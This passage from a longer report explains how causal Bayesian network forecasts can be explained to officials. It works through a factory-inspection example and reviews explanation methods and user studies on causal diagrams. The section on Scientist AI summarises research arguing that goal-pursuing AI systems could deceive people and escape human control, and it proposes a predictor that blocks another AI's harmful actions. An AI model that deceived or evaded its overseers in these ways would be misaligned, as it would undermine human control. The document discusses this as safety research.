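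The published graphs are not always a fair standard either. Tench and Demeester left out a network from forensic psychology because many of its arrows were diagnostic, including one from violence to age. They also note that a model could reasonably link a kinked breathing tube to blood flow through the lungs, although Alarm has no such link. Scoring models against these graphs can therefore favour one that has memorised them over one that reasons about causes.

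A language model that recalls published knowledge can help the ministry learn whether machine guards prevent injuries. But a high score on a famous network does not show that the model can predict how managers respond to this inspectorate's visits. The ministry could test this by asking the model and its own inspectors about facts in its unpublished records, such as whether foundries adopt measures more often than offices after a visit, and comparing their answers.

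## Explaining a forecast from the network

An analyst who forecasts that inspecting every site instead of none would lower the accident rate by 4.4 percentage points will have to explain why to a minister. In the inspection network, inspecting every site raises the share of sites with measures by 40 points, from 30% to 70%. Having measures everywhere instead of nowhere lowers the accident rate by 11 points, from 22.0% to 11.0%. The forecast is the product of these two effects, 0.40 × 11 = 4.4 points.

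A minister who distrusts the forecast can now say which part they distrust. If they think hurried inspectors would raise adoption by only 20 points, they can redo the calculation and get 2.2.

### The case for transparency

People who call these models transparent point first to the graph, which shows what the analyst assumes about causes and effects. A critic can dispute these assumptions one at a time. For example, a union official might accept that measures prevent accidents but object that visits also make workers more careful. The analyst can then add the arrow I → A and fill in the accident table again without changing the other tables.

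Each number in the network also has its own meaning. The entry 0.7 in the table for S is the share of visited sites that have measures, so a clerk can check it by counting, and an inspector can judge whether it sounds right. A single weight in a neural network usually can't be interpreted this way, because its effect depends on many other weights. A reader can also trace a conclusion along the paths that lead to it. In the inspection graph, visits affect accidents only through measures, so the two steps above account for the whole effect.

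Part of this case holds for every Bayesian network, and part depends on reading the arrows as causes:

| Feature | In any Bayesian network | Only with the causal reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A missing arrow | Two variables are independent, given certain others | One variable has no direct effect on the other |
| The entry 0.7 | 70% of visited sites have measures | 70% of sites would have measures if the ministry ordered visits |
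| A path | Shows how news about one variable changes what we believe about another | Shows how a policy changes the outcome |
| A replaced table | Describes a different population | Forecasts a policy |

The altered graph R ← I → S, for example, gives the same probabilities as the original for any inference from observations, such as how likely a site with an accident is to be high-risk, but the opposite forecast for the policy. The minister needs the claims in the right-hand column for a policy forecast.

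Reading a network causally may also make it easier to follow. Lacave and Díez argue in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that people tend to interpret events as causes and effects, and so find causal models easier to build, modify and understand.

### Explaining the model and its reasoning

Lacave and Díez distinguish explanations of the model, of its reasoning and of the evidence. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, add explanations of decisions.

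An explanation of the model describes what the network contains before anyone queries it. For the inspectorate, it could read: "Inspectors visit 80% of high-risk sites and 20% of the others. Of the sites they visit, 70% have measures, compared with 30% of the rest. Measures halve the accident rate at both kinds of site." Such summaries teach newcomers about a field and help experts find mistakes. Lacave and Díez mention that explanations from a program called Elvira helped to debug HEPAR-II, a medical network.

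The breakdown of the 4.4 points also explains the model, but it is valid only because visits raise adoption equally at both kinds of site. If visits instead raised adoption by 50 points at high-risk sites and 33.3 at low-risk ones, the average would still be 40, but the effect on accidents would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.333 × 5 = 5.0 points. Multiplying the two averages would still give 4.4, which is too low. An analyst should check that a simple breakdown matches the full calculation before showing it to anyone.

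An explanation of the reasoning shows how evidence led to a conclusion. Derks and de Waal distinguish predictive reasoning, from causes to effects; diagnostic reasoning, from effects to causes; and inter-causal reasoning, between two causes of the same effect. Suppose the inspectorate hears of an accident at a site whose risk it does not know. The probability that the site is high-risk rises from 40% to 69%, because 1,104 of the 1,590 recorded accidents happened at high-risk sites. If the inspectorate then learns that the site had no measures, the probability falls to 62%, because 608 of the 980 accidents at sites without measures happened at high-risk sites.

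As we saw, 91.4% of inspected sites with an accident are high-risk, whether or not they had measures. For uninspected sites with an accident, the figure is 40%, again with or without measures. The fall therefore does not come from explaining away, a familiar inter-causal pattern that would also lower the probability. Under explaining away, the lack of measures would be enough to explain the accident, so we would have less reason to suspect dangerous work.

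Learning that the site had no measures matters because it makes it less likely that the site was inspected. Among all sites with an accident, 57% were inspected, but among those without measures only 43% were. The site was therefore probably not inspected, and because inspectors mostly skip low-risk sites, it is more likely to be low-risk. The evidence travels along S ← I ← R, and a program that traces paths can report this.

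Lacave and Díez call an explanation micro-level when it shows how one variable's probability responds to its neighbours, such as the fall from 57% to 43%. A macro-level explanation follows the whole route from the evidence to the conclusion. They also include hypothetical questions about what the system would have concluded from other evidence. For example, if the inspectorate had learned that the site did have measures, the probability of high risk would have risen to 81%. That figure applies to a different observation and is not an estimate of what would have happened at this site if somebody had installed guards.

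### Explaining the evidence and the decision

Explaining the evidence means finding values of the other variables that account for what we observed. The oldest method, the most probable explanation, picks the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. For an accident in the inspection network, it picks a high-risk site that inspectors visited and that had safety measures. This combination covers 28% of accidents, more than any other, because so many high-risk sites fit that description. The explanation is perverse because it lists the visit and the safety measures among the reasons for the accident.

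A newer method, the most relevant explanation, may leave variables out. It compares how probable the evidence is when a description h holds and when it does not:

generalised Bayes factor = P(evidence | h) / P(evidence | not h)

The description with the highest factor wins. For an accident, some of the candidates are:

| Description | Share of accidents | Generalised Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
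| High risk, no measures | 38% | 3.45 |
| High risk | 69% | 3.41 |
| High risk, inspected, no measures | 24% | 3.00 |
| Inspected | 57% | 1.70 |
| No measures | 62% | 1.46 |
| High risk, inspected, measures | 28% | 1.36 |

The top-ranked explanation is now sensible, and Derks and de Waal found a similar improvement on Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease. For a patient's shortness of breath, the most probable explanation included values for a trip to Asia and an X-ray, while the most relevant explanation was bronchitis alone. But the factor still measures association, so "inspected" scores 1.70, the misleading ratio the official found at the start, and ranks above "no measures".

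An explanation of a decision tells users whether they know enough to act. Suppose the ministry sends a specialist team after an accident if the site is more likely than not to be high-risk. If the probability of high risk is 69%, it would send one. The same-decision probability is the chance that it would still do so after learning something more. If the ministry checked the visit log, it would have a 57% chance of finding a visit, which would raise the probability of high risk to 91.4%. Otherwise that probability would drop to 40%, and the ministry would not send the team. The same-decision probability is only 57%, so the log is worth checking. If the ministry asked about measures instead, the probability of high risk would become 81% or 62%, and the ministry would send the team in both cases.

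For a policy, sensitivity analysis is more useful. It changes the numbers in the tables to see which could alter the choice. With a visit costing £1,000 and an accident £30,000, the best choice for a single round of visits was to inspect only the high-risk sites. That choice holds as long as between 47% and 97% of visited sites adopt measures. Three of the network's nine numbers, the share of high-risk sites and the two present rates of inspection, do not affect the choice. A different estimate of how many foundries there are would change the forecast of total accidents but not which sites to visit.

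### Causal explanation trees

In *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012) objected that standard methods can offer wet grass as an explanation of rain. Their method considers only variables that can causally influence the event being explained. It also separates that event from everything else we know. For example, if we know that it rained and ask why the grass is wet, the method should be able to answer "rain" without also having to explain why it rained.

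The method builds a tree. For each candidate cause X, it works out how probable the event e would be if someone set X to each of its values, and combines the results into a measure called causal information flow. When there are no other observations, the flow at the first step is

flow(X → e) = Σₓ [P(x) × P(e | do(x)) / P(e)] × log₂ [P(e | do(x)) / P̄]

where P̄ is the average of P(e | do(x)), weighted by P(x). The flow is zero if setting X makes no difference to the event. The candidate with the largest flow becomes the root, with a branch for each of its values. On each branch the method treats that value as set from outside and looks for the next variable in the same way. It stops when the largest remaining flow falls below a chosen minimum.

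For an accident in the inspection network, the flows are 0.255 for risk, 0.084 for measures and 0.013 for visits. Risk goes at the root and measures come next on both branches. Visits then have no flow left, because they act only through measures. Each completed path gets a label, log₂ of the event's probability under those interventions divided by its ordinary probability of 15.9%:

| Path | Accident rate | Label |
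| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk, no measures | 40% | +1.33 |
| High risk, measures | 20% | +0.33 |
| Low risk, no measures | 10% | −0.67 |
| Low risk, measures | 5% | −1.67 |

A positive label means that the path makes an accident more likely than usual. The tree ranks the paths sensibly, but it omits inspections, the only thing the ministry controls. An explanation's usefulness depends on what the reader can change, so an analyst can restrict the candidates to inspection visits. The tree then has two short branches, +0.23 for no visit and −0.15 for a visit.

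Nielsen and colleagues compared their causal trees with older methods on three small networks. In one, a drug lowers men's recovery rate from 70% to 60% and women's from 30% to 20%. For a patient who recovered, the most probable explanation and an earlier kind of tree both gave the explanation that the patient was male and took the drug. The causal tree ranked being male and not taking the drug highest. The examples are convincing, but the researchers judged the explanations by their own intuition. The method also requires causal sufficiency, faithfulness and a graph in which every edge is directed.

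The method also has a weakness when we use it to explain a particular case. Suppose we know that the site had no measures. The method keeps this observation fixed while it considers a visit, so it compares visited and unvisited sites that lack measures. Both groups have an accident rate of 22.0%, so the method finds no effect from the visit. But a visit might have led this site to adopt measures. To allow for that, we need to compare the same site with and without the visit.

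### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if he is male and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. Changing either fact alone would not have got her the loan, so a simple "but for" test identifies neither as a cause.

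Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causation, meaning what caused an outcome in a particular case, address this problem by holding some of the actual facts fixed while they change a suspected cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the rejection. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit a cause. But this approach returns only yes or no, and it has to search through every set of facts that could be held fixed. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable.

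Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling and call the result probabilistic causal impact. To score one suspected cause, a program repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw values for all the chance events in the model.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the cause in question, and a set of other facts, called witnesses, to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values. This tests sufficiency, meaning whether the outcome still happens.
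4. Run it again with the same chance events and witnesses but different values for the suspects. This tests necessity, meaning whether the outcome changes.
5. For a yes-or-no outcome, count a success if the outcome happens in the first run and not in the second.

The score is the share of successes multiplied by how often a randomly drawn set of suspects includes the cause. For other kinds of outcome, the analyst can replace the last step with a measure of how far the two results differ.

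In a more realistic version of the bank, it checks 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects everyone it does not check, and sometimes overrides the result of a check. Bob also has bad credit and also gets no loan. The table compares the new scores with Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which holds no witnesses fixed:

| Suspected cause | Pearl's measure | New score, no witness | New score, failed check as a possible witness |
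| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's gender | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice's credit | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob's gender | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob's credit | 0.860 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

Alice's gender ranks above her credit only in the last column. The scores are safer for ranking the causes of one person's outcome than for comparing people. Alice's bad credit scores higher than Bob's, although the bank probably never looked at hers and very probably rejected him because of his. In half of the draws, the program holds Bob's failed check fixed, so his credit can't affect the decision through the check.

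We can apply the method to an accident at a high-risk site with no visit and no measures, holding the risk fixed and testing one suspect at a time. Each suspect is then equally likely to be drawn, so we can skip the final multiplication. If measures never cause accidents, they would prevent one in 20% of draws, so the missing measures score 0.20. A visit would change the outcome in 0.4 × 0.20 = 8% of draws. If the program holds the lack of measures fixed in half of its draws, a visit cannot change the outcome in that half, so the missing visit scores 0.04.

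Answers about a particular accident depend on an assumption that we cannot test with the records. If having an accident with the measures were independent of having one without them, the score for the missing measures would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 instead of 0.20. Urbaniak and colleagues say they assume a causal model and leave open whether it is right.

Sampling is faster than the exhaustive search. In the paper's tests, with a one-hour limit on inexpensive hardware, the exhaustive search ran out of time at 17 variables, while sampling handled at least 73. With 89 variables, sampling still identified the right cause 85% of the time. It can miss a cause that shows up only when the program holds a rare combination of facts fixed, but drawing more samples reduces that risk.

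### Objections

Large networks are too complex to read. The graph that tabu search learned from the COVID-19 data had 171 arrows, and some variables had as many as 14 parents. Even if all the variables were yes-or-no, the table for a variable with 14 parents would have 16,384 rows. The number of paths can be even larger. If 20 variables are ordered so that each affects all the later ones, 262,144 directed paths lead from the first to the last.

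Readers may not need the whole network to follow one forecast. The analyst can drop every variable that does not affect the outcome, show the few strongest paths and give more detail on request. Explanation trees do this automatically. This approach is reasonable for sparse graphs, but somebody has to choose what to leave out, and many weak paths may add up to a large effect. The tree for accidents also shows that a reasonable rule can omit the variable the reader is asking about.

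Another objection is that people do not reason by updating probabilities. Lacave and Díez concede that this makes Bayesian networks harder to explain than programs that imitate human reasoning, such as MYCIN, a 1970s medical system that could list the rules behind its advice. Derks and de Waal add that correct results often look wrong to users. The fall from 69% to 62% is a mild example, since many people would expect an accident at a site without measures to make the site look more dangerous.

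MYCIN's way of combining uncertain rules was inconsistent and could give wrong results, so its explanations could accurately describe bad reasoning. An explanation doesn't have to follow the steps of the calculation. For example, "Of 980 accidents at sites without measures, 608 were at high-risk sites" is correct and requires no knowledge of Bayes' rule, though only experiments with readers can show whether such wording helps.

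The most serious objection is that an explanation based on a wrong graph is wrong even if it is clear. Using the altered graph, an analyst could tell the minister that visits make sites high-risk, that high-risk sites have far more accidents, and that inspecting every site would therefore do harm. This explanation fits the records and is as easy to follow as the correct one.

Such a clear explanation helps readers catch an absurd arrow, because anyone who hears that inspectors turn offices into foundries will object. It is much less helpful for catching an omission, since an explanation built from paths shows nothing where an arrow is missing. The breakdown of the 4.4 points, for example, does not mention conscientious managers or overworked inspectors. An honest explanation should therefore list the main missing arrows and the tables that the policy might change alongside the paths, although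 readers will still only be able to dispute what they know something about.

### Scientist AI

Some AI safety researchers want to build the same kind of transparency into very capable AI systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems that pursue goals could deceive people and escape human control. They propose Scientist AI, a system without goals that would only explain and predict. People could use it for research, or to block another AI system's action when the predicted probability of harm is too high.

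Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories in the form of causal models, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory would specify which variables matter and which directly cause which. Its weight would be proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data, and the prior would shrink exponentially as the theory's description gets longer. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty on length to favour sparse causal models that people can read, much like the theories of human science.

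The system would average its predictions over all plausible theories, including those with different causal structures. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally short, but an action has a 10% chance of causing serious harm under the first and no chance under the second. The average is 5%, which may be enough to block the action. A system that used only one theory might choose the second and report zero risk.

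As with the three inspection graphs, averaging cannot settle which way the arrows point. A preference for short theories hardly helps, because all three graphs need nine numbers. Scientist AI would have more information than four columns of records, since Bengio and colleagues would give it existing scientific theories to consider as hypotheses, but the direction of the arrows would have to come from those theories.

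The paper also admits that readable theories do not guarantee readable answers. A question rarely mentions all the causes of the thing it asks about, so the inference machine has to average over the unknown causes and the possible structures. An exact calculation would take too long, so a neural network would approximate it. The paper compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition how a stream will move, and may be unable to explain that judgement in words. Some of the system's predictions would likewise be roughly correct but hard to interpret fully. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations of any part of an answer. The paper adds that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with short theories and small neural networks.

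In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal more specific. It describes a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor judges each statement and uses them to reach its answer, much as a sketch of a proof can make a mathematician more confident in a theorem. The system can then return the statements along with the answer. Training would penalise an explanation that sounds plausible but does not support the conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent.

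The paper's main theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It does not show that people could follow the explanations. One essential step, separating "someone claimed X" from "X is true" throughout the training data, has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one researchers were building.

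Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, and these would never appear in an explanation. A sceptic can recompute the 4.4 points by hand from the nine numbers in the inspection network, but a reader of the Explainer's statements would have to trust a neural network for the probability of each one.

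## Whether the explanations help people decide

People may like a correct explanation of a forecast without making better decisions because of it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their choices. People who design structure learning algorithms rarely do this. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg surveyed 234 papers on such algorithms from five AI conferences between 2000 and 2022 and found none that tested whether a person could use the resulting graph for a task.

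### Which explanations people say they understand

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues showed 20 people a network about a homicide case and four explanations of its conclusions. One drew the chains of reasoning as a tree, one described possible scenarios, one gave a table with three levels of detail, and one put the most probable explanation into sentences. Only three participants said they had basic knowledge of Bayesian networks.

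Thirteen people could draw no conclusion from the table, while 12 drew one from the scenarios without doubts. Eleven said that the network itself gave the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the sentences, but participants often asked what the arrows, colours and percentages meant. The scenarios had an advantage, because other researchers had designed this network to demonstrate them. Both the survey and the full study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), recorded only whether people thought they understood, not whether their conclusions were correct.

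In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) tested a method that follows the evidence through the network. A factor argument is a route, or several joined together, by which evidence changes the probability of the variable in question. A program finds the strongest arguments, merges those whose effects depend on each other, and describes each step in words such as "strongly more likely".

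The study recruited 25 people who worked in computer science or engineering and excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each participant judged explanations of two cases from Asia, the small network about lung disease. The study compared the method being tested with a plain statement of how the probability had changed and with an older "incremental" method, which separates the evidence that supports the change from the evidence that does not. All three kinds of explanation came with pictures of the network.

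| Explanation | Easy to follow (1 to 5) | Helped me understand (1 to 5) | Votes for most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |
| Incremental method | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |

The lead in votes is large, but the 41 votes came from only 21 people and are, again, opinions about the explanations. In a separate test on seven networks, the probabilities implied by the factor arguments differed from a standard algorithm's by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. Asking people how helpful an explanation seems would not reveal such an error.

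### What people count as a good explanation

Designers of explanation methods have often defended them by appealing to their own intuitions. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four methods with other people's intuitions. They turned two small networks into stories about alien diseases or the ecology of lakes, and gave participants the probabilities as frequencies out of 1,000. In one experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation of an event. In another, 165 people rated explanations that the researchers supplied.

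In one network, disease A alone could cause a fever, while disease B caused it only together with C or D. The other network had a disease with two influences, a genetic risk and a vaccine. The table shows how well each method's ranking of explanations matched how often people gave them (1 is a perfect match), and how well it agreed with people's ratings:

| Method | Match, fever | Match, vaccine | Agreement with ratings, fever (maximum 7) | Agreement with ratings, vaccine (maximum 3.5) |
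| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Explanation tree without causal reading | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Causal explanation tree, scores only | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

The causal scores and the most relevant explanation did best in both networks, though neither predicted the fever explanations well. People split almost evenly between "B and C" (43%) and "A" (40%), even though B and C together were less probable than A.

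Building the causal tree, instead of only using its scores, reduced the match to 0.06 for the fever and 0.77 for the vaccine. A tree that starts with disease A mentions A on every branch, so it can never offer "B and C" alone. An analyst who wants explanations that people recognise as good could therefore score all the candidates causally and show more than one. These results don't show whether such explanations lead to better decisions.

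### Decisions with and without causal information

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 online workers in the United States to advise a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. One group saw only the question, a second also read a text about the causes of body weight, and a third saw the question with the same information as a diagram, with plus and minus signs on the arrows.

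Without causal information, 88.8% of people chose correctly, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. Chance could explain the difference between the text and the diagram, but it is unlikely to explain why people did worse with either than with no information. People who said the diagram had helped them were right no more often than those who said it had not.

Three further experiments covered other subjects and compared people with and without experience of them:

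| Decision and participants | Correct, no causal information | Correct, with causal information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, new participants | 89.1% | 77.4% (diagram) |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
| The same, new participants | 66.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
| Managing diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% (diagram) |
| Saving for retirement | 70.3% | 58.0% (text or diagram) |
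| Preventing diabetes, people without it | 68.9% | 66.1% (text or diagram) |
| Preventing diabetes, people with type 2 | 100% | 41.7% (text or diagram) |

The two rows for people with diabetes come from only 23 and 19 participants, and the difference among the 23 could easily be due to chance. The results for weight, and for diabetes management among people without diabetes, are much more reliable because each appeared in two separate samples.

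Confidence moved in the same directions. With a diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% for the weight question, but rose from 41.7% to 68.8% for the diabetes question among people without the disease.

Participants could use causal diagrams to answer questions about invented systems. When Zheng and colleagues asked which switches would make an imaginary conveyor belt run fastest, 92.0% of those with a diagram answered correctly. Accuracy was 81.0% across three invented systems, compared with 65.2% for the real decisions about retirement and diabetes. The real questions may have been harder, so this comparison alone does not show that prior knowledge caused the lower accuracy.

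### Why a correct diagram can make choices worse

People who think they know a subject don't seem to ignore the diagram. Zheng and colleagues found no sign that experienced participants spent less time on each question. If participants had ignored the diagram, they also should have done as well as those who never saw one, but they did worse.

Kleinberg and Marsh (2020), in *Tell me something I don't know*, tried making people aware of the gaps in their knowledge before they made five decisions about diabetes. Some participants had to explain step by step how diabetes develops and how treatment controls it, while others only listed its characteristics. In a second experiment, some took a 24-question quiz on diabetes first. The results for people without the disease were:

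| Before the decisions | Correct, no diagram | Correct, diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Explained the causes | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| No quiz | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Both exercises removed the harm, but neither helped people decide better with the diagram than without it. People may have combined the diagram with what they knew, or gone back to relying on their own knowledge, and the experiments don't show which. Explaining the causes had no detectable effect on people with diabetes.

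These results also suggest that diagrams can harm people who don't know the subject, not only those who do. In Zheng's experiments, a diagram about managing diabetes had helped people without the disease. In Kleinberg and Marsh's study, diagrams about diabetes led such people to make worse choices unless they had first examined their own knowledge. However, Zheng's diagram was simple and made for a single question, while Kleinberg and Marsh used two diagrams, with up to six factors each, for all five questions.

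In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2021) tested how such extra information affected three decisions about weight. People chose correctly 84.1% of the time with a small diagram containing only the causes needed for the question, 68.3% with no diagram, and 68.1% with a large diagram that included the same causes among many others. In a second experiment, highlighting the relevant part of the large diagram raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.7%. Accuracy without a diagram was 65.4%, so the highlighted diagram was probably better than none, but that difference could be due to chance.

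Adding even a little can do harm. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, report that a small amount of information beyond what the right answer needed made decisions worse. Korshakova and her colleagues varied the size of the diagram for 598 people, who made eight decisions about subjects such as careers, health and money:

| Variables in the diagram | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
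| Correct choices | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

The decline is modest. Everyone saw a diagram, so the experiment does not show whether a diagram of any of these sizes was better than no diagram. In another experiment, with 797 people, diagrams with a feedback loop led to more correct choices than diagrams without one (74% against 69%). That result does not apply directly to causal Bayesian networks, because their graphs cannot contain loops.

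We should be careful about concluding that smaller diagrams make people reason better, because the smallest ones showed only the path to the answer that the researchers had marked as correct, so they also worked as a hint. Someone promoting a policy could give the same kind of hint.

A small diagram can also mislead. In one question from *It's Complicated*, the small diagram showed a chain leading from food advertisements through diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96.4% of people chose to improve the diet, the direct cause. With the small diagram, only 44.3% did, and 54.5% chose to avoid the advertisements. With the large diagram, 84.6% still chose the diet. Other experiments have also found that people prefer to intervene at the start of a chain, and removing variables from a diagram can make a variable look like the start when it is not.

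In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to make four decisions about health and money and explain their choices. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% when they received it as text and 50.1% when they received it as a diagram. Many of their reasons involved things the diagram didn't show. One participant rejected medicine because people already take too much of it. Another rejected a healthy diet as the hardest option to keep up, while someone else called it one of the easier ones.

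People who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or practicality tended to do better than others when they had no causal information, but not when they had a diagram. Among people who read a text, those whose beliefs partly matched it did worse. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied only on it did better. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that it is hard to reconcile a model with beliefs that only partly match it.

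This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers developed their categories from the same answers they analysed and did not measure what participants knew. The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. A diet does not prevent weight gain if someone abandons it after a week, so participants who considered practicality may have had a good reason for giving a "wrong" answer.

### Direct explanations and stories

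Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of putting the same graph into words. Their program wrote two texts from one list of the graph's facts. The direct text named the variables, the direction of each effect and what to adjust for. The other text was a story in which invented characters met the same causes in sequence. Each of 240 people read one kind of text about two models, one of private tutoring and exam results, the other of interest rates and inflation. Everyone also saw the graph and the figures before and after an intervention.

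People who read the stories answered 91.5% of questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for those who read the direct texts. In the main analysis, the estimated advantage was only 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.3, which does not establish an overall benefit. A secondary analysis did find a significant benefit. The questions were too easy to separate the two texts well, since 77% of participants got all six right. Readers of the stories felt more present in the situation, with a rating of 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.2 for the direct texts, but they did not trust the model more.

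The clearest gain, about nine points, was on two questions about estimating a total effect. Readers had to recognize the mistake of holding an intermediate variable fixed, as an official does by comparing only sites with the same safety measures. A story that follows a visit to its consequences might make that mistake easier to spot, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating with more questions.

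Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people use the graph, the direct text and the story as they liked. All 24 used the graph or its figures to work out the structure. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. One did not understand why leaf area mattered to a rice crop until they read in the story that large leaves make the plants more likely to fall over. But 22 complained about length, repetition or jargon, and seven found the story distracting. When asked, 21 wanted a short explanation first, with more available on request. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that switching between formats improved people's answers.

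### Presenting the inspection forecast

Suppose the minister must choose between inspecting every site and inspecting only the high-risk ones. The analyst could first show the accident rate and cost of each option, with a diagram of the four variables that explain the difference. Beside the diagram, the analyst could note that a visit prevents 0.08 accidents at a high-risk site and 0.02 at a low-risk one. If the network had 40 variables, the other 36 could go in an appendix with the full tables.

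However, the warning about hurried inspectors belongs on the first page, even though the graph does not show it. A useful rule is to keep whatever could change the decision and move the rest, even if this makes the page less tidy.

Compulsory measures would prevent more accidents than inspecting every site, but a minister who sees the chain from visits to measures to accidents may favour visits because they come first, as people favoured avoiding food advertisements. If the law could require the measures, the analyst should put the forecasts for both policies beside the chain.

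Before showing the diagram, the analyst could ask the minister to explain how visits prevent accidents. This is an easy precaution to take, given the results for people without diabetes, but it may not help someone who has spent years inspecting factories. It may be better to go through the arrows with such a person and ask which ones conflict with their experience. Nobody has tested this, but it would at least reveal any partial disagreement.

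The analyst can check that readers have understood by asking a question whose answer follows from the graph, such as how many accidents extra visits would prevent if every site already had safety measures. The answer under the inspection graph is none. Trying the page on twenty colleagues would reveal confusing labels, but would not show whether it improves decisions. The ministry would need about 290 readers with the explanation and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 70% to 80%.

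### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies tested ministers or civil servants on policy decisions. The largest recruited online workers, who gave quick advice to imaginary people. Officials have more time, can question the analyst, and are accountable for the result. They also know their subject and may hold firm views about it, which could make a diagram harder for them to use.

The diagrams in the experiments by Zheng, Kleinberg and their colleagues showed the direction of effects but did not forecast the result of each option. A minister would receive both the graph and the forecast, and could follow the forecast without understanding the graph. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers would have to give everyone the forecast but only half the participants the explanation. They would also need to use larger networks, because Korshakova's largest diagram had 11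 variables, while the graphs learned from the COVID-19 data had 45.

We also don't know how often readers notice a wrong arrow. The decision experiments used only diagrams that the researchers believed to be correct. In the interviews by Deng and colleagues, 14 of the 24 people checked their judgements against another format, their own experience or outside evidence, and some questioned the model when it conflicted with what they knew. But their paper cites earlier work in which making a model more transparent did not necessarily help people detect its errors.

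Researchers could use the inspection example to test whether readers notice errors in a graph. They could give one group the correct graph and another the version in which inspections make sites dangerous, include each graph's forecast, and count how many readers in each group object. A third group could receive a graph that omits the effect of inspectors' workload on safety measures, to test whether readers miss an omission more often than a wrong arrow.
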